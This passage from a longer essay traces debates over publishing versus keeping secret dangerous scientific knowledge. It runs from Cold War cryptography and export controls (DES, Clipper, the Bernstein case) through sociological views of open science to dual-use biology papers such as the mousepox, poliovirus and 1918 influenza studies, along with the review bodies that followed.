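The first three intervals are short, considering how few outsiders were working on codes. The people who already knew the secret underestimated these outsiders. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* describes how an insider named Arenth read an early account of Diffie and Hellman's concept and thought they had little idea how to make it work. A month later they had made it work, and Arenth concluded that "non-secret encryption", the British name for the method, was no longer secret.

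As far as outsiders know, GCHQ made little practical use of public-key cryptography during those years, so keeping it secret gained Britain little except a delay in its use by others. The NSA eventually adopted RSA, a public-key method, for its secure telephones.

Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher by encrypting many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looking for differences in the results that occur more often than chance would predict. An IBM team knew of it by 1974, while designing what became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's cipher for unclassified data. The National Security Agency knew of it too. IBM strengthened the cipher against the attack but, after talking to the agency, kept its reasons secret. The method stayed secret until the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it in 1990.

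This is probably the best case for secrecy in the dispute. The designers protected the cipher that Americans were about to use before they hid the attack, and for some sixteen years the NSA may have been able to use the attack against others. But secrecy did harm here too. Other designers did not know what to guard against, and the Japanese cipher FEAL, published in 1987, proved very weak against the attack. Critics of DES also saw unexplained changes to the cipher and suspected the NSA of building in a hidden weakness.

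Critics of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) were right to be suspicious, but the weakness was in the length of its key, not in the part of the cipher they suspected. The NSA had tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so an exhaustive search became 256 times easier than with 64 bits. In 1979 Inman, the NSA's director, called the charge that his agency had tampered with the standard to weaken it "totally false". Diffie and Hellman had argued publicly that the key was too short, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, proved them right by building a machine that found a DES key in less than three days.

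Four discoveries are too few to give a general rate of rediscovery, and the sample cannot include secrets the agencies still hold. However, Inman told Congress in 1980 that none of the outsiders' ideas so far had been new to the government. If that was true, outsiders were repeatedly rediscovering what the government already knew, and his staff mainly feared what those outsiders might find in the next ten years.

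### Why publication helped the defenders

A good cipher protects a message, while a hydrogen bomb gives no one comparable protection from another hydrogen bomb. Diffie and Hellman published a means of defence that hostile governments could use, but so could banks, hospitals and private citizens. Defenders also gain more than attackers from extra computing power, because adding one bit to a good cipher's key adds almost no work for the user but doubles the work of anyone trying every key.

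Publication also helps people find out whether a cipher is secure. Its designers may fail to break it only because they have missed a flaw. If any one team has a 20 per cent chance of finding the flaw, a single team will miss it 80 per cent of the time, but ten independent teams will all miss it only about 11 per cent of the time. Similar arithmetic had worked against Szilard, who needed every laboratory to keep quiet, but it helps cryptographers because they need only one team to report the flaw. Cryptographers had recommended since the nineteenth century that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and publication is the most demanding way to test that.

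In 1993 the government introduced the Clipper chip, a device that encrypted telephone calls with a secret cipher. Officials would hold copies of the keys so that police could carry out authorised wiretaps. Nearly all the written comments the government received were hostile. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could defeat the police access while keeping the encryption. The government's chosen reviewers had not prevented this flaw. Few people bought the device.

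The argument for publishing ciphers is weaker for publishing attacks on them, because defenders may need time to replace a weak system, as with the weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026. A published attack on an enemy's cipher also gives the enemy a reason to stop using it.

Johnson reports that in 1979 an expert panel judged codebreaking by the NSA's G Group to be at an all-time peak, so the agency had a great deal to lose if smaller countries bought better cipher machines. Intelligence from codebreaking can warn of an attack or help a negotiator, and the people it protects will probably never hear of it. Inman told Congress that members of its intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which publication had caused the country to lose vital information. He could not describe the cases in public, so his critics could not check or answer his claim.

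Inman later said that the losses were smaller than he had feared because, although good ciphers became available, few people outside governments wanted them for a long time. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he told Corrigan-Gibbs. Hellman pointed out that people who did use strong ciphers often made mistakes that let an agency read their messages anyway. These are two men's opinions, and Inman had left the NSA long before he gave his. They cannot show what the agency would have read if the research had stayed secret.

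### Bernstein and the export rules

After failing to control publication, the government concentrated on products. In the mid-1990s an American company generally needed a State Department licence to export encryption software with a key longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a DES key has 65,536 times as many. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, used a network of university computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

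The restrictions could not keep strong encryption from foreigners, because foreign firms made it too. Johnson cites a March 1994 study that found 1,952 encryption products in thirty-three countries. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) describes how Microsoft and other companies wanted to sell their best security abroad, while the NSA and the FBI argued publicly for limits. Many companies found it simpler to sell one weak version everywhere, so the rules left Americans less secure as well.

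The rules also distinguished oddly between ideas and products. In 1994 the State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a book containing the source code of several ciphers but not a floppy disk with the same code. Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The department told him he needed a licence to publish them, and he sued in 1995.

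Bernstein argued that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The government replied that it was regulating what the code could do, since a computer could run it to encrypt messages. Both descriptions are true, which made the case harder than Morland's, since no machine could turn his article into a bomb. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, because officials could refuse a licence without a firm deadline or court review.

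In May 1999, an appeals panel agreed with Patel in *Bernstein v. United States* by two votes to one. The full appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed the export rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Companies could now export most retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review. Anyone could post publicly available source code online after notifying the government, though some controls and embargoes remained. The court sent the case back to Patel, who dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. As in the *Progressive* case, the government backed down before the courts settled the constitutional question.

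The lawsuit probably hastened the change, but it was not the only cause. Companies and many members of Congress had been pressing for it for years, and the NSA had changed its position too. According to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the agency supported looser export rules in the late 1990s, and its defensive branch had already begun quietly helping to secure private communications. During the DES debate, some NSA staff had argued that protecting one's own messages matters more in the long run than reading the enemy's.

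### Second thoughts

Inman eventually came close to that view. When Corrigan-Gibbs asked whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would worry less about damage to the agency's eavesdropping and more about how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to companies. He took the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter's design as proof that weak private security could gravely harm the country. Hellman had made much the same argument to Stanford's lawyer in 1977.

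Hellman later regretted how he had made up his mind during the dispute over DES and his papers. He recalled thinking "Forget about what's right", and that he had a tiger by the tail and would never have more influence on society. Years later he watched *The Day After Trinity*, a documentary in which scientists from the atomic bomb project tried to explain why they had kept working after Germany's defeat. He thought they had decided what they wanted to do and then found reasons for it, and that he had done the same. He still believed he would have done most of the same things, but he acknowledged that he had not stopped to ask whether his discovery might be as bad as theirs.

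## The norm of open science and Cold War secrecy

Fermi thought that publication was basic to scientific morality, and Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942) explained why science might need such beliefs to work. His essay came out while the *Physical Review* still held unpublished fission papers.

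Merton thought that the goal of science was to extend certified knowledge, and that four norms served this goal. *Universalism* requires scientists to judge a claim by the evidence, whatever the race, nationality or religion of the person who makes it. *Organized skepticism* requires them to suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence, even about beliefs that a church or government holds sacred. *Disinterestedness* means that scientists rarely gain by cheating because other experts check their work so closely, not that they are unselfish people.

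He called the fourth norm *communism*, in the general sense of common ownership. Under this norm, scientific findings belong to everyone, and the discoverer keeps only a claim to recognition. Boyle's law carries Boyle's name, but neither he nor his heirs could decide who used it.

This arrangement gives ambitious scientists a reason to share their discoveries, because they earn recognition only for what they publish, and usually only if they publish first. Merton therefore regarded quarrels over priority as a normal result of the system. Publication also lets other people check findings for mistakes, so disinterestedness and skepticism both depend on it.

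Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". His example was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left many of his discoveries unpublished. The novelist Aldous Huxley had written that people admire Cavendish's genius but feel that such a man is "selfish and anti-social". Cavendish gained nothing by his silence, and Merton took Huxley's disapproval as a sign that scientists have a duty to publish. The silence also wasted other people's time. Georg Ohm had to rediscover Ohm's law decades after Cavendish had anticipated it, as James Clerk Maxwell found when he edited Cavendish's electrical papers in 1879.

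Merton's essay does not discuss scientists who withhold a finding because it is dangerous. In a later footnote he remarked that Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of the social consequences of their work, but he did not say whether those consequences ever justified secrecy.

### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher, gave another reason for openness. In "The Republic of Science" (1962), he asked how thousands of scientists divide up their work when nobody directs them. He compared them to people assembling a large jigsaw puzzle, who do best when they work in sight of each other, so that whenever one person fits a piece, the rest can see what has become possible. A supervisor who gave each helper a separate pile of pieces would lose most of the benefit of having helpers.

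Polanyi thought scientists could govern themselves in the same way. No one understands all of science, but each scientist can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these neighbourhoods overlap. A chemist who cannot assess astronomy can rely on physicists who can. Common standards therefore spread through the whole community without a central authority.

Polanyi was arguing mainly against governments that wanted to plan research, but secrecy also interferes with scientists' ability to learn from each other's results. If ten research groups can see each other's work, 45 pairs of groups can exchange ideas. If security officers divide them into five compartments of two groups each, only five pairs can. Polanyi's argument is weaker for a project with a known goal and a short deadline, where a director may be able to identify the work needed. The wartime bomb project was like this, but Oppenheimer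 still insisted that the leading scientists at Los Alamos talk to each other.

### What secret research loses, and what replaced it

Secrecy deprives researchers of the usual reward for their work, recognition from outsiders. James Ellis of GCHQ, for example, died in November 1997, a few weeks before the agency acknowledged his work on public-key cryptography. Secrecy also makes people repeat work. In *Removing Knowledge*, the historian of science Peter Galison (2004) mentions radio astronomers who learned that American intelligence agencies had long known important facts about the astronomers' best instruments.

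Secrecy may waste the most money by preventing outside criticism. Galison lists secret military projects that he thinks could not have survived open review, including a nuclear-powered aircraft and the X-ray laser, a proposed defence against missiles. Another, the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft, cost about $2.7 billion and never worked. Open projects can also be expensive failures, and Galison does not compare failure rates, so his list shows only that secrecy can protect a bad idea for a long time.

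Scientists who worked in secret knew about these problems and created substitutes for open scientific exchange. In "Secret Science" (2000), the historian Peter Westwick describes a classified community in the American national laboratories, with its own reports, meetings and journals. The NSA started a technical journal for its staff in 1956, and the Pentagon's research agency later sponsored a classified *Journal of Defense Research*. Reviewers with security clearances assessed secret proposals. From 1952 the United States also had two competing weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, whose designers had reason to look for faults in each other's work.

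Credit was harder to replace. Breit's promise of delayed publication had worked for the discoverers of plutonium, who waited only about five years, but such a promise works badly when the secret lasts for most of a career. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied Livermore in the 1980s, found that weapons designers gained standing among colleagues largely by getting their designs chosen for nuclear tests. That standing was of little use to a designer who wanted a university job.

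These substitutes worked well enough to produce reliable weapons and strong ciphers. They worked best where many cleared experts understood the subject and a test could settle an argument. But they could still fail, as with the X-ray laser. According to William Broad's *Teller's War* (1992), Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons design at Livermore, thought Edward Teller had given senior officials a far too optimistic account of the laser. Woodruff wrote letters to correct it, but the laboratory's director would not let him send them. Newspapers did not report the dispute until 1987.

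In this case, reviewers with security clearance had found the problem. But Woodruff could take his criticism only to his superiors, whereas a scientist in an open field could have published it without asking the director. Merton had warned that people abuse expert authority when qualified colleagues can no longer control them. He had pseudo-science in mind, but a secret programme allows much the same abuse, because the officials who pay for it are laymen and hear from few experts.

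### Whether scientists really follow the norm

Merton's critics doubted that open science worked as he described. The sociologist Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks, speaking to them several times over more than three years. "Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists" (1974) reported that the scientists recognised an opposite for each of Merton's norms. For example, they expected good scientists to be strongly committed to their own theories. Many also defended secrecy, since a scientist who talked too early might lose a discovery to a rival or have to retract a mistake. Mitroff concluded that science needs both sets of norms, because someone without a stubborn attachment to an idea might give it up too soon.

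The study is good evidence that secrecy is an ordinary part of scientific life. But the moon scientists were mostly protecting results they meant to publish, and they kept them secret to get the recognition that Merton said drove the system. This kind of secrecy ends when the paper is ready. A government may keep a discovery secret indefinitely, and the discoverer usually does not decide when to release it.

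Historians have also asked why Merton described science so favourably. In a 1983 essay, David Hollinger read Merton's norms as part of a defence of democracy against fascism. Merton's own essay supports this reading. In it, he wrote that a Nuremberg decree could not invalidate the Haber process, a method of making ammonia, and attacked the Nazi claim that nearly all great physicists had been Aryans. He first published it as "Science and Technology in a Democratic Order".

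The ideal's wartime origin does not make it inaccurate, but it helps explain what Merton overlooked. He looked for threats to openness in dictatorships and private patents, and he could not have known that his own government was organising the largest secret research project in history.

Some critics pointed to scientists who broke the rules. Merton argued that people's reactions to a breach reveal the norm, and that they reaffirm it when they condemn the violation. In 1914 ninety-three German scientists and scholars signed a patriotic manifesto, and scientists on both sides then accused enemy colleagues of nationalistic bias. Their behavior violated the norm of universalism, but the accusations would have made no sense unless everyone accepted that norm.

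This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a few secretive scientists disprove the norm, but it makes the theory hard to test because both obedience and disobedience can count in its favour. Gobatie (1985), in *Merton's normative structure and the contemporary scientific enterprise*, objected that Merton used "norm" ambiguously, both for what scientists do and for what they ought to do.

In June 1940, scientists protested against the publication of the Berkeley letter. By Merton's test, this reaction shows that physicists who worked on fission had by then adopted a norm of secrecy, at least for one subject in an emergency. The duty to publish therefore seems strong but conditional, and Merton does not specify the conditions in his essay.

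### Shils and Galison on the growth of secrecy

After the war, the government's secrecy rules covered far more than a few physicists and their papers. The sociologist Edward Shils, who had helped the atomic scientists campaign for civilian control of atomic energy, tried to explain why in *The Torment of Secrecy* (1956). He accepted that the country had some real secrets to protect, but thought investigators such as Senator Joseph McCarthy had turned this limited practical task into a hunt for disloyal people, which did little to protect those secrets.

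Shils argued that a free society has to balance publicity, privacy and secrecy. Americans traditionally wanted public business done in the open and distrusted anyone who claimed special knowledge. After the atomic bomb, they had to live with secrets they believed their survival depended on, and many came to suspect the people who knew those secrets. They demanded tighter secrecy while exposing the private lives and opinions of scientists. In his view, Britain kept at least as many official secrets with less distress because its public was more willing to leave them to a governing class.

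The comparison is suggestive, but two countries are little evidence for a theory, and Britain also had spy scandals. Shils was surely right that rules about information become rules about people, because someone has to decide who may be trusted with a secret. By the time he wrote, officials had already refused visas to many foreign scientists.

Galison estimated how much the government had hidden. He calculated that it made 33 million classification decisions in 2001. At ten pages each, they covered 330 million pages, or about 250 million after subtracting the pages that officials declassified. Harvard's libraries added about 60 million pages in a year. He put the total stock of classified writing at about 8 billion pages, against 7.5 billion in the Library of Congress, and compared 4 million people with security clearances to 500,000 college professors. He concluded that the classified world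 was "on the order of five to ten times larger than the open literature" that reaches libraries.

Galison's own figures do not quite support this. The ratio of people is eight to one, but many people with clearances are soldiers or clerks who write no research. The two stocks of pages are about the same size. The ratio of new pages is about four or five to one, assuming ten pages per decision. An official estimate from 1994, which Galison mentions but considers out of date, was three pages. That would reduce the annual total from 330 million pages to about 100 million, before subtracting any that were released.

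Most of these pages also repeat existing secrets. Only 260,678 of the decisions in 2001 were original. The rest were *derivative*, meaning that a new document became secret because it used information from an older one. Shapin gives figures for 2015 of 53,425 new classification actions and 52.8 million derivative ones, or nearly a thousand for each new action. The same secret may appear in thousands of memos, whereas a library tries to avoid buying the same book twice. Galison's estimate is therefore a better measure of the size of the bureaucracy than of how much knowledge is missing from the libraries.

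Galison's argument about method is stronger. He argues that officials who classify a whole field produce more secret documents than they can manage and hinder their own researchers. If they remove only the critical facts, a reader can often reconstruct them, because scientific facts are connected. Galison compares removing individual facts to trying to make a picture unreadable by picking off single pixels. He traces how officials gradually released information on one method of enriching uranium. By 1952 they had released so much that the main secret left was that the equipment belonged to the plant at Oak Ridge.

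Quist, the classification specialist, also worried that the system had no agreed principles. Galison reports that Quist looked for some in trade secret law and cited the recipe for Coca-Cola as a model of a well-kept secret. The comparison is poor by Müller's test of consent, since the company could publish its recipe without endangering anyone.

### The Corson panel

Some government advisers wanted much less secrecy. In 1970 a Pentagon task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz told the secretary of defense that even disclosing information unilaterally would be better than the existing system. According to Galison, the task force pointed out that secrecy had not stopped Britain and China from building hydrogen bombs, and that the United States led in fields it had opened, such as transistors and computers. The country might have led in those fields anyway, which weakens the second point.

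By the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was using American science to improve its weapons. In January 1982, Admiral Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, suggested that other fields might need something like the voluntary review he had arranged for cryptography. That August, the Defense Department intervened shortly before an engineering conference in San Diego, and authors withdrew about a hundred unclassified papers.

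The National Academies had meanwhile set up a panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. Intelligence agencies briefed its members, which gave them an advantage over the uncleared academics on the cryptography group. The panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of Western technology. It attributed very little of the resulting military damage to universities and open publication, and far more to spying, illegal sales and legal trade.

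The panel therefore recommended "security by accomplishment", meaning that the country would protect itself by staying ahead, which openness helped it to do. Whether openness preserves a larger lead than secrecy depends on how much secrecy slows each side. Suppose that American scientists produce *r* useful results a year and that a rival learns of each one after *d* years. The rival is then *r* × *d* results behind. If secrecy reduces *r* by 10 per cent and lengthens *d* by only 5 per cent, the lead shrinks to 94.5 per cent of its original size (0.90 × 1.05). If secrecy reduces *r* by the same amount but doubles *d*, the lead grows by 80 per cent.

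The case for openness thus depended on the panel's finding that little of the damage came from universities, since restricting them would then hardly lengthen *d*. The finding was plausible but hard to verify, because an intelligence agency can sometimes trace a smuggled machine but can rarely find out what a Soviet engineer learned from a journal.

The panel thought that most university research should be completely open and that the government should classify the small part that really needed secrecy. Between these it left a narrow grey area, where limited restrictions short of classification might be justified. Research belonged there only if it met all of these conditions:

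1. The technology was developing rapidly, and little time separated basic research from its application.
2. It had identifiable direct military uses, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
3. Acquiring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

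For government-funded work in the grey area, the panel suggested excluding citizens of certain countries from direct participation and sending papers to the funding agency at the same time as to a journal. The agency would have sixty days to ask for changes but could not insist on them unless it classified the work. This resembled the cryptographers' arrangement. Wallerstein warned in an appendix that other fields would be harder to handle, because the government would find it far more difficult to judge the importance of any single paper.

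The conditions are much clearer than the Atomic Energy Act's "all data". Officials must still predict military benefits, and to apply the last condition they must know what foreign laboratories can do. That last condition is sensible, though, because it rules out restricting knowledge that the Soviet Union could get elsewhere.

### Directive 189

President Reagan adopted a simpler rule in National Security Decision Directive 189, issued on 21 September 1985. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over the results of federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency must classify them. It may not restrict unclassified research or its publication, except as a statute provides. Agencies should decide whether classification is appropriate before they award a grant.

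The directive thus left out the panel's grey area, which spared researchers the vague requests that had troubled cryptographers. But an official with a moderate worry now has to choose between doing nothing and classifying the research, which requires clearances and locked rooms. A university that does not allow secret work on campus may then have to give up the project.

The protection is also limited to federally funded work, and because it gives way to statutes, the Atomic Energy Act and the export laws still apply. It covers only fundamental research, defined as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. A university that signs a contract giving a sponsor control over publication may therefore lose the protection.

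Officials have often strayed from the directive and then returned to it. After the attacks of September 2001, agencies put more restrictions on unclassified research. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* describes a later Pentagon policy that again made classification the normal means of control. Under that policy, managers also should not run fundamental research in ways that led to restrictions on publication or on foreign researchers.

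The directive is still in use. COGR (2025), an association of research universities, reports that Defense Department guidance cleared for release in August 2025 reaffirmed it. Under the guidance, officials should avoid publication reviews and export restrictions on fundamental research unless a law or regulation explicitly requires them. They should presume that the department's basic research and its applied research on university campuses are fundamental.

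The newer restrictions mostly concern people, money and partners. The department, since renamed the Department of War, revised its guide in March 2026 for judging the risk of foreign influence in fundamental research projects before it funds them, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026). The department also told some universities to audit their foreign collaborations by 31 August 2026 and end problematic ones to stay eligible for federal research money. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) calls for automated vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects where appropriate. It also calls for reducing excessive classification because such classification keeps useful experts out of secret work.

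Scientists can therefore still publish fundamental research freely, but they may be unable to conduct it with the colleagues they choose. Defenders of these measures can reply that a foreign partner learns things in a laboratory that never appear in a paper, so a rule about publication was never enough. But the measures are hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's earlier promise about foreign researchers and with Merton's view that nationality should be irrelevant in science.

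## Publishing dangerous biology after 2001

The Corson panel of 1982 had worried about the Soviet Union, a state with its own laboratories and spies. In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American senators and news organisations, infecting twenty-two people and killing five. After that, officials also had to worry that a small group or one person might misuse published biology research.

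Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, note that physicists had dealt with this problem for decades, whereas most biologists had not thought about weapons since a 1972 treaty outlawed biological ones. Physicists had used "dual use" for research with both civilian and military applications, but biologists came to use the term for research done for good ends whose results could also do serious harm. Nearly all of this biological research was unclassified, so under President Reagan's Directive 189 officials had no ready way to restrict it. Journal editors could still refuse to publish a paper.

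Because the feared user had changed, the number of people who could repeat an experiment mattered more, and much of the dispute was about that number. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people have the skill to carry out a published method, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to misuse it in a given year. The chance that somebody tries is then about 1 per cent a year. If better equipment brings the method within reach of 100,000 people, the chance rises to nearly 10 per cent.

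### The mousepox paper

Canberra scientists Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw were trying to control Australia's mouse plagues with a virus that would sterilise the mice. They used mousepox, which is related to smallpox but does not harm people. In January 1998, according to *Designer Bugs* (Cohen 2002), they added a gene that affects the immune system, hoping to make the contraceptive work better. All ten mice died, although their strain normally survives mousepox. By November the researchers knew that the altered virus also killed 60 per cent of vaccinated mice. "What have we created here?" Ramshaw asked. If someone could alter smallpox in the same way, the vaccine might no longer protect people.

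Later accounts sometimes describe a more sweeping result. In *Dual-use decision making*, the philosopher Nicholas Evans writes that the virus killed all the vaccinated mice and 60 per cent of the resistant ones. Cohen's figures are probably right, because he interviewed Jackson.

Two committees had approved the experiment in advance, one at CSIRO, the national research agency that employed Jackson, and one that advised the government on genetic engineering. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* reports that the researchers had mentioned a small chance of producing a virus that suppressed immunity and killed the mice. Jackson recalled that neither committee raised anything beyond routine containment. The committees were looking for risks to people and the environment from the virus itself, which cannot infect people, so they had no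 reason to ask what somebody might do with the knowledge.

Before submitting the paper, Jackson and Ramshaw consulted colleagues and two leading experts on smallpox, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the results. The head of CSIRO asked the government, which found no breach of the treaty on biological weapons and did not object. This finding answered a legal question, since the treaty bans weapons and does not mention journal articles. But *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, by Gregory Lewis and colleagues, reports that the government also feared another group might add such a gene to a contagious virus without realising what could happen.

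The *Journal of Virology* published the paper in February 2001. The journal had published similar work in 1996 and 1998, so nobody expected trouble. According to GMWatch's *Killer virus sparks bioweapon fears*, Jackson told reporters that he and Ramshaw had wanted to warn the public that "this potentially dangerous technology is available" and to make other scientists careful.

In retrospect, Jackson also defended the paper by saying that four earlier ones had described the same gene making a poxvirus more lethal. This defence fits poorly with his wish to warn people. If the danger was already in print, his paper mainly drew attention to it, which can help an attacker as well as warn others. A spokesman for Porton Down, the British biodefence laboratory, said that such warnings inevitably risk "bringing possibilities to the attention of the unscrupulous", as the Federation of American Scientists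 reports. Jackson's remark also covers only the increase in lethality. He did not say that any of the earlier papers had tested vaccinated animals, and the result in vaccinated animals was what caused the alarm.

Ramshaw had drawn some of the attention by mentioning the forthcoming paper to *New Scientist* during an interview about something else. Jackson thought the magazine sensationalised the work. *Mouse contraceptives gone bad* (2001), in the trade publication BioCentury, was calmer. It argued that anyone who knew immunology should have expected a lethal virus, and expressed doubt that genetic engineering would soon be an efficient way to make weapons.

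Both researchers had thought it better to make the information public than to suppress it, but their openness led to the end of their project. According to the Federation of American Scientists, CSIRO stopped making its staff available for interviews and later ended the research early because security concerns had overshadowed its original purpose.

### Polio, the 1918 influenza and the milk supply

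In July 2002 *Science* published a paper by Eckard Wimmer and his colleagues at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, who had built infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. The Pentagon's research agency had paid for the work. No biosecurity board existed to review the manuscript, and the journal printed it in full after ordinary peer review.

After publication, the geneticist Craig Venter called the work irresponsible, and several members of Congress introduced a resolution criticising *Science* for publishing it. Wimmer answered that he had wanted to prove that such a synthesis was possible so that governments would plan for it. The demonstration itself was the hazard, and cutting the methods section would not have concealed it. It was also what health officials most needed to know, because if a laboratory can make a virus from a sequence, eradicating the disease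 no longer guarantees that it is safe to stop vaccinating.

Many more people reviewed the third paper. In 2005 a team that included scientists from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reconstructed the influenza virus that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. During peer review at *Science*, someone recognised that publication might be controversial, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). The authors were urged to consult the CDC and two offices of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Then the office of the secretary of health raised concerns, and the government asked its new biosecurity advisory board for an opinion at short notice.

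The board voted unanimously for publication but suggested changes to the text. *Science* published the paper without those changes, alongside an editorial. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, wrote that he would have printed the paper even if the board had voted against it. Some of the authors worked for one of the agencies they were supposed to consult.

Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University built a mathematical model of a toxin attack on the American milk supply, without doing any laboratory work, to estimate how many people it would poison and which precautions would help most. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted the paper and sent proofs to reporters. In late May 2005 Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the health department, asked the National Academy of Sciences to hold the paper back, saying terrorists could use it as a road map.

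The academy extended the embargo and met with officials to hear their specific concerns. Its council decided to publish the article exactly as the journal had accepted it, with a commentary by the academy's president, Bruce Alberts. The article appeared on 28 June, about four weeks late. Wein had meanwhile described the threat in the *New York Times* on 30 May, so the idea was already public while the delay kept the calculations from other researchers.

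Alberts argued that a terrorist could already find everything useful in the paper on the internet. Simonson's worry resembled the compilation argument the government had used against *The Progressive*, but he had no law like the Atomic Energy Act that he could enforce, so he could only make a request. A short delay would have been more useful if dairies and regulators had been able to fix the weak points in that month, but Wein and Liu were publishing partly because they thought the existing voluntary precautions were inadequate.

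### The editors, the Fink committee and the board

Some microbiologists worried about their own papers before officials did. In 2002 Ronald Atlas, the president of the American Society for Microbiology, asked the National Academies to arrange a meeting because some authors wanted to leave out details that others might misuse. The society was reluctant to allow this, since readers could not repeat an experiment without its methods.

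The meeting took place in January 2003, and the next month the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals published a joint statement. (The National Academies date it to 2004.) The editors promised to print enough detail for others to reproduce experiments and to deal responsibly with security questions. They also accepted that an editor might occasionally decide that the likely harm of publishing a paper outweighed the benefits, and that such a paper should be "modified or not published".

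The statement's signatories admitted that they could not capture dangerous information "with lists or definitions", so an author could learn little from it about what an editor would refuse. Fourteen years later there were still no agreed guidelines.

The microbiology society had meanwhile started screening manuscripts. Its journals received about 14,000 in 2002, of which a few hundred got a closer look because they dealt with microbes or toxins that the government controlled. Editors referred only two to the society's publications board. A screen based on a list of microbes is easy to run, but it would have missed the mousepox paper because mousepox was not on the list.

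A committee of the National Research Council under the geneticist Gerald Fink took a different approach. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, appeared in October 2003 and is usually called the Fink report. It listed seven classes of experiment that deserved review because they would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
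3. make a microbe more virulent, or a harmless one dangerous;
4. make a microbe spread more easily;
5. change which species it can infect;
6. help it escape diagnosis or detection;
7. help someone turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon.

Jackson and Ramshaw's finished paper fit at least two of these classes. The list fit the other three papers less well, since it did not mention rebuilding a known virus or modelling an attack. In 2007 the new advisory board drew up its own list and added re-creating extinct microbes.

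The Fink committee recommended that reviewers examine research at its earliest stages, with review at publication as a further safeguard, not the main one. It observed that by the time a scientist submits a manuscript, colleagues may already have heard the results at meetings or in conversation. The committee trusted scientists to govern themselves and endorsed Directive 189.

On the committee's advice, the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2005. The board could advise agencies, researchers and journals but not give them orders. Its members saw that almost any biological research might be misused, so in 2007 they defined a narrower category, *dual-use research of concern*. It covered research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture,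 the environment or equipment.

The words "reasonably anticipated" and "directly" do the most to narrow the definition. But experiments can surprise researchers. Jackson and Ramshaw had thought their lethal result unlikely, so a reviewer using the definition could sensibly have approved their proposal and then been alarmed by their manuscript. Imperiale and Casadevall, who both served on the board for its first nine years, think the definition succeeded in leaving fields such as cancer research alone. But they found that in practice most scientists, reviewers and editors could not determine what a result might reasonably lead to.

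### How often review changed a paper

The board reviewed six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012. The National Academies observe that some people took this small number to mean there was little dangerous research, while others thought it was going unnoticed. Nobody can tell which view is right, because journals do not pool records of the papers they reject or alter on security grounds, and there is no record of papers that authors decided not to submit.

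According to Imperiale and Casadevall, journals nearly always published papers on dangerous biology in full. Editors usually asked the authors to add more about their safety and security precautions, and often published an accompanying editorial on the value of the research.

In 2013, scientists at the California health department reported what seemed to be a new botulinum toxin that no available treatment could neutralise. They and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to publish the findings but withhold the genetic sequence until there was an antidote. Voluntary withholding was simple because the danger lay in the sequence itself, which the 2011 typology classes as a data hazard.

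Without the sequence, however, other laboratories could neither check the claim nor start work on a treatment. Later tests showed that existing antitoxins did neutralise the toxin. The decision was defensible given what the editors knew, but it slowed down the researchers who could have shown the editors they were wrong. If the danger had been real, the secrecy would have delayed the antidote that was supposed to make it unnecessary.

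Editors also have reason to refuse few papers because most of those flagged as dangerous may be harmless. If 10,000 papers include two dangerous ones, and reviewers catch both but wrongly flag 1 per cent of the rest, they will hold up about fifty harmless papers for each dangerous one. The microbiology society's two referrals out of 14,000 papers suggest that its editors raised few false alarms, though they could have done this by being so lenient that they missed dangerous papers.

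### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

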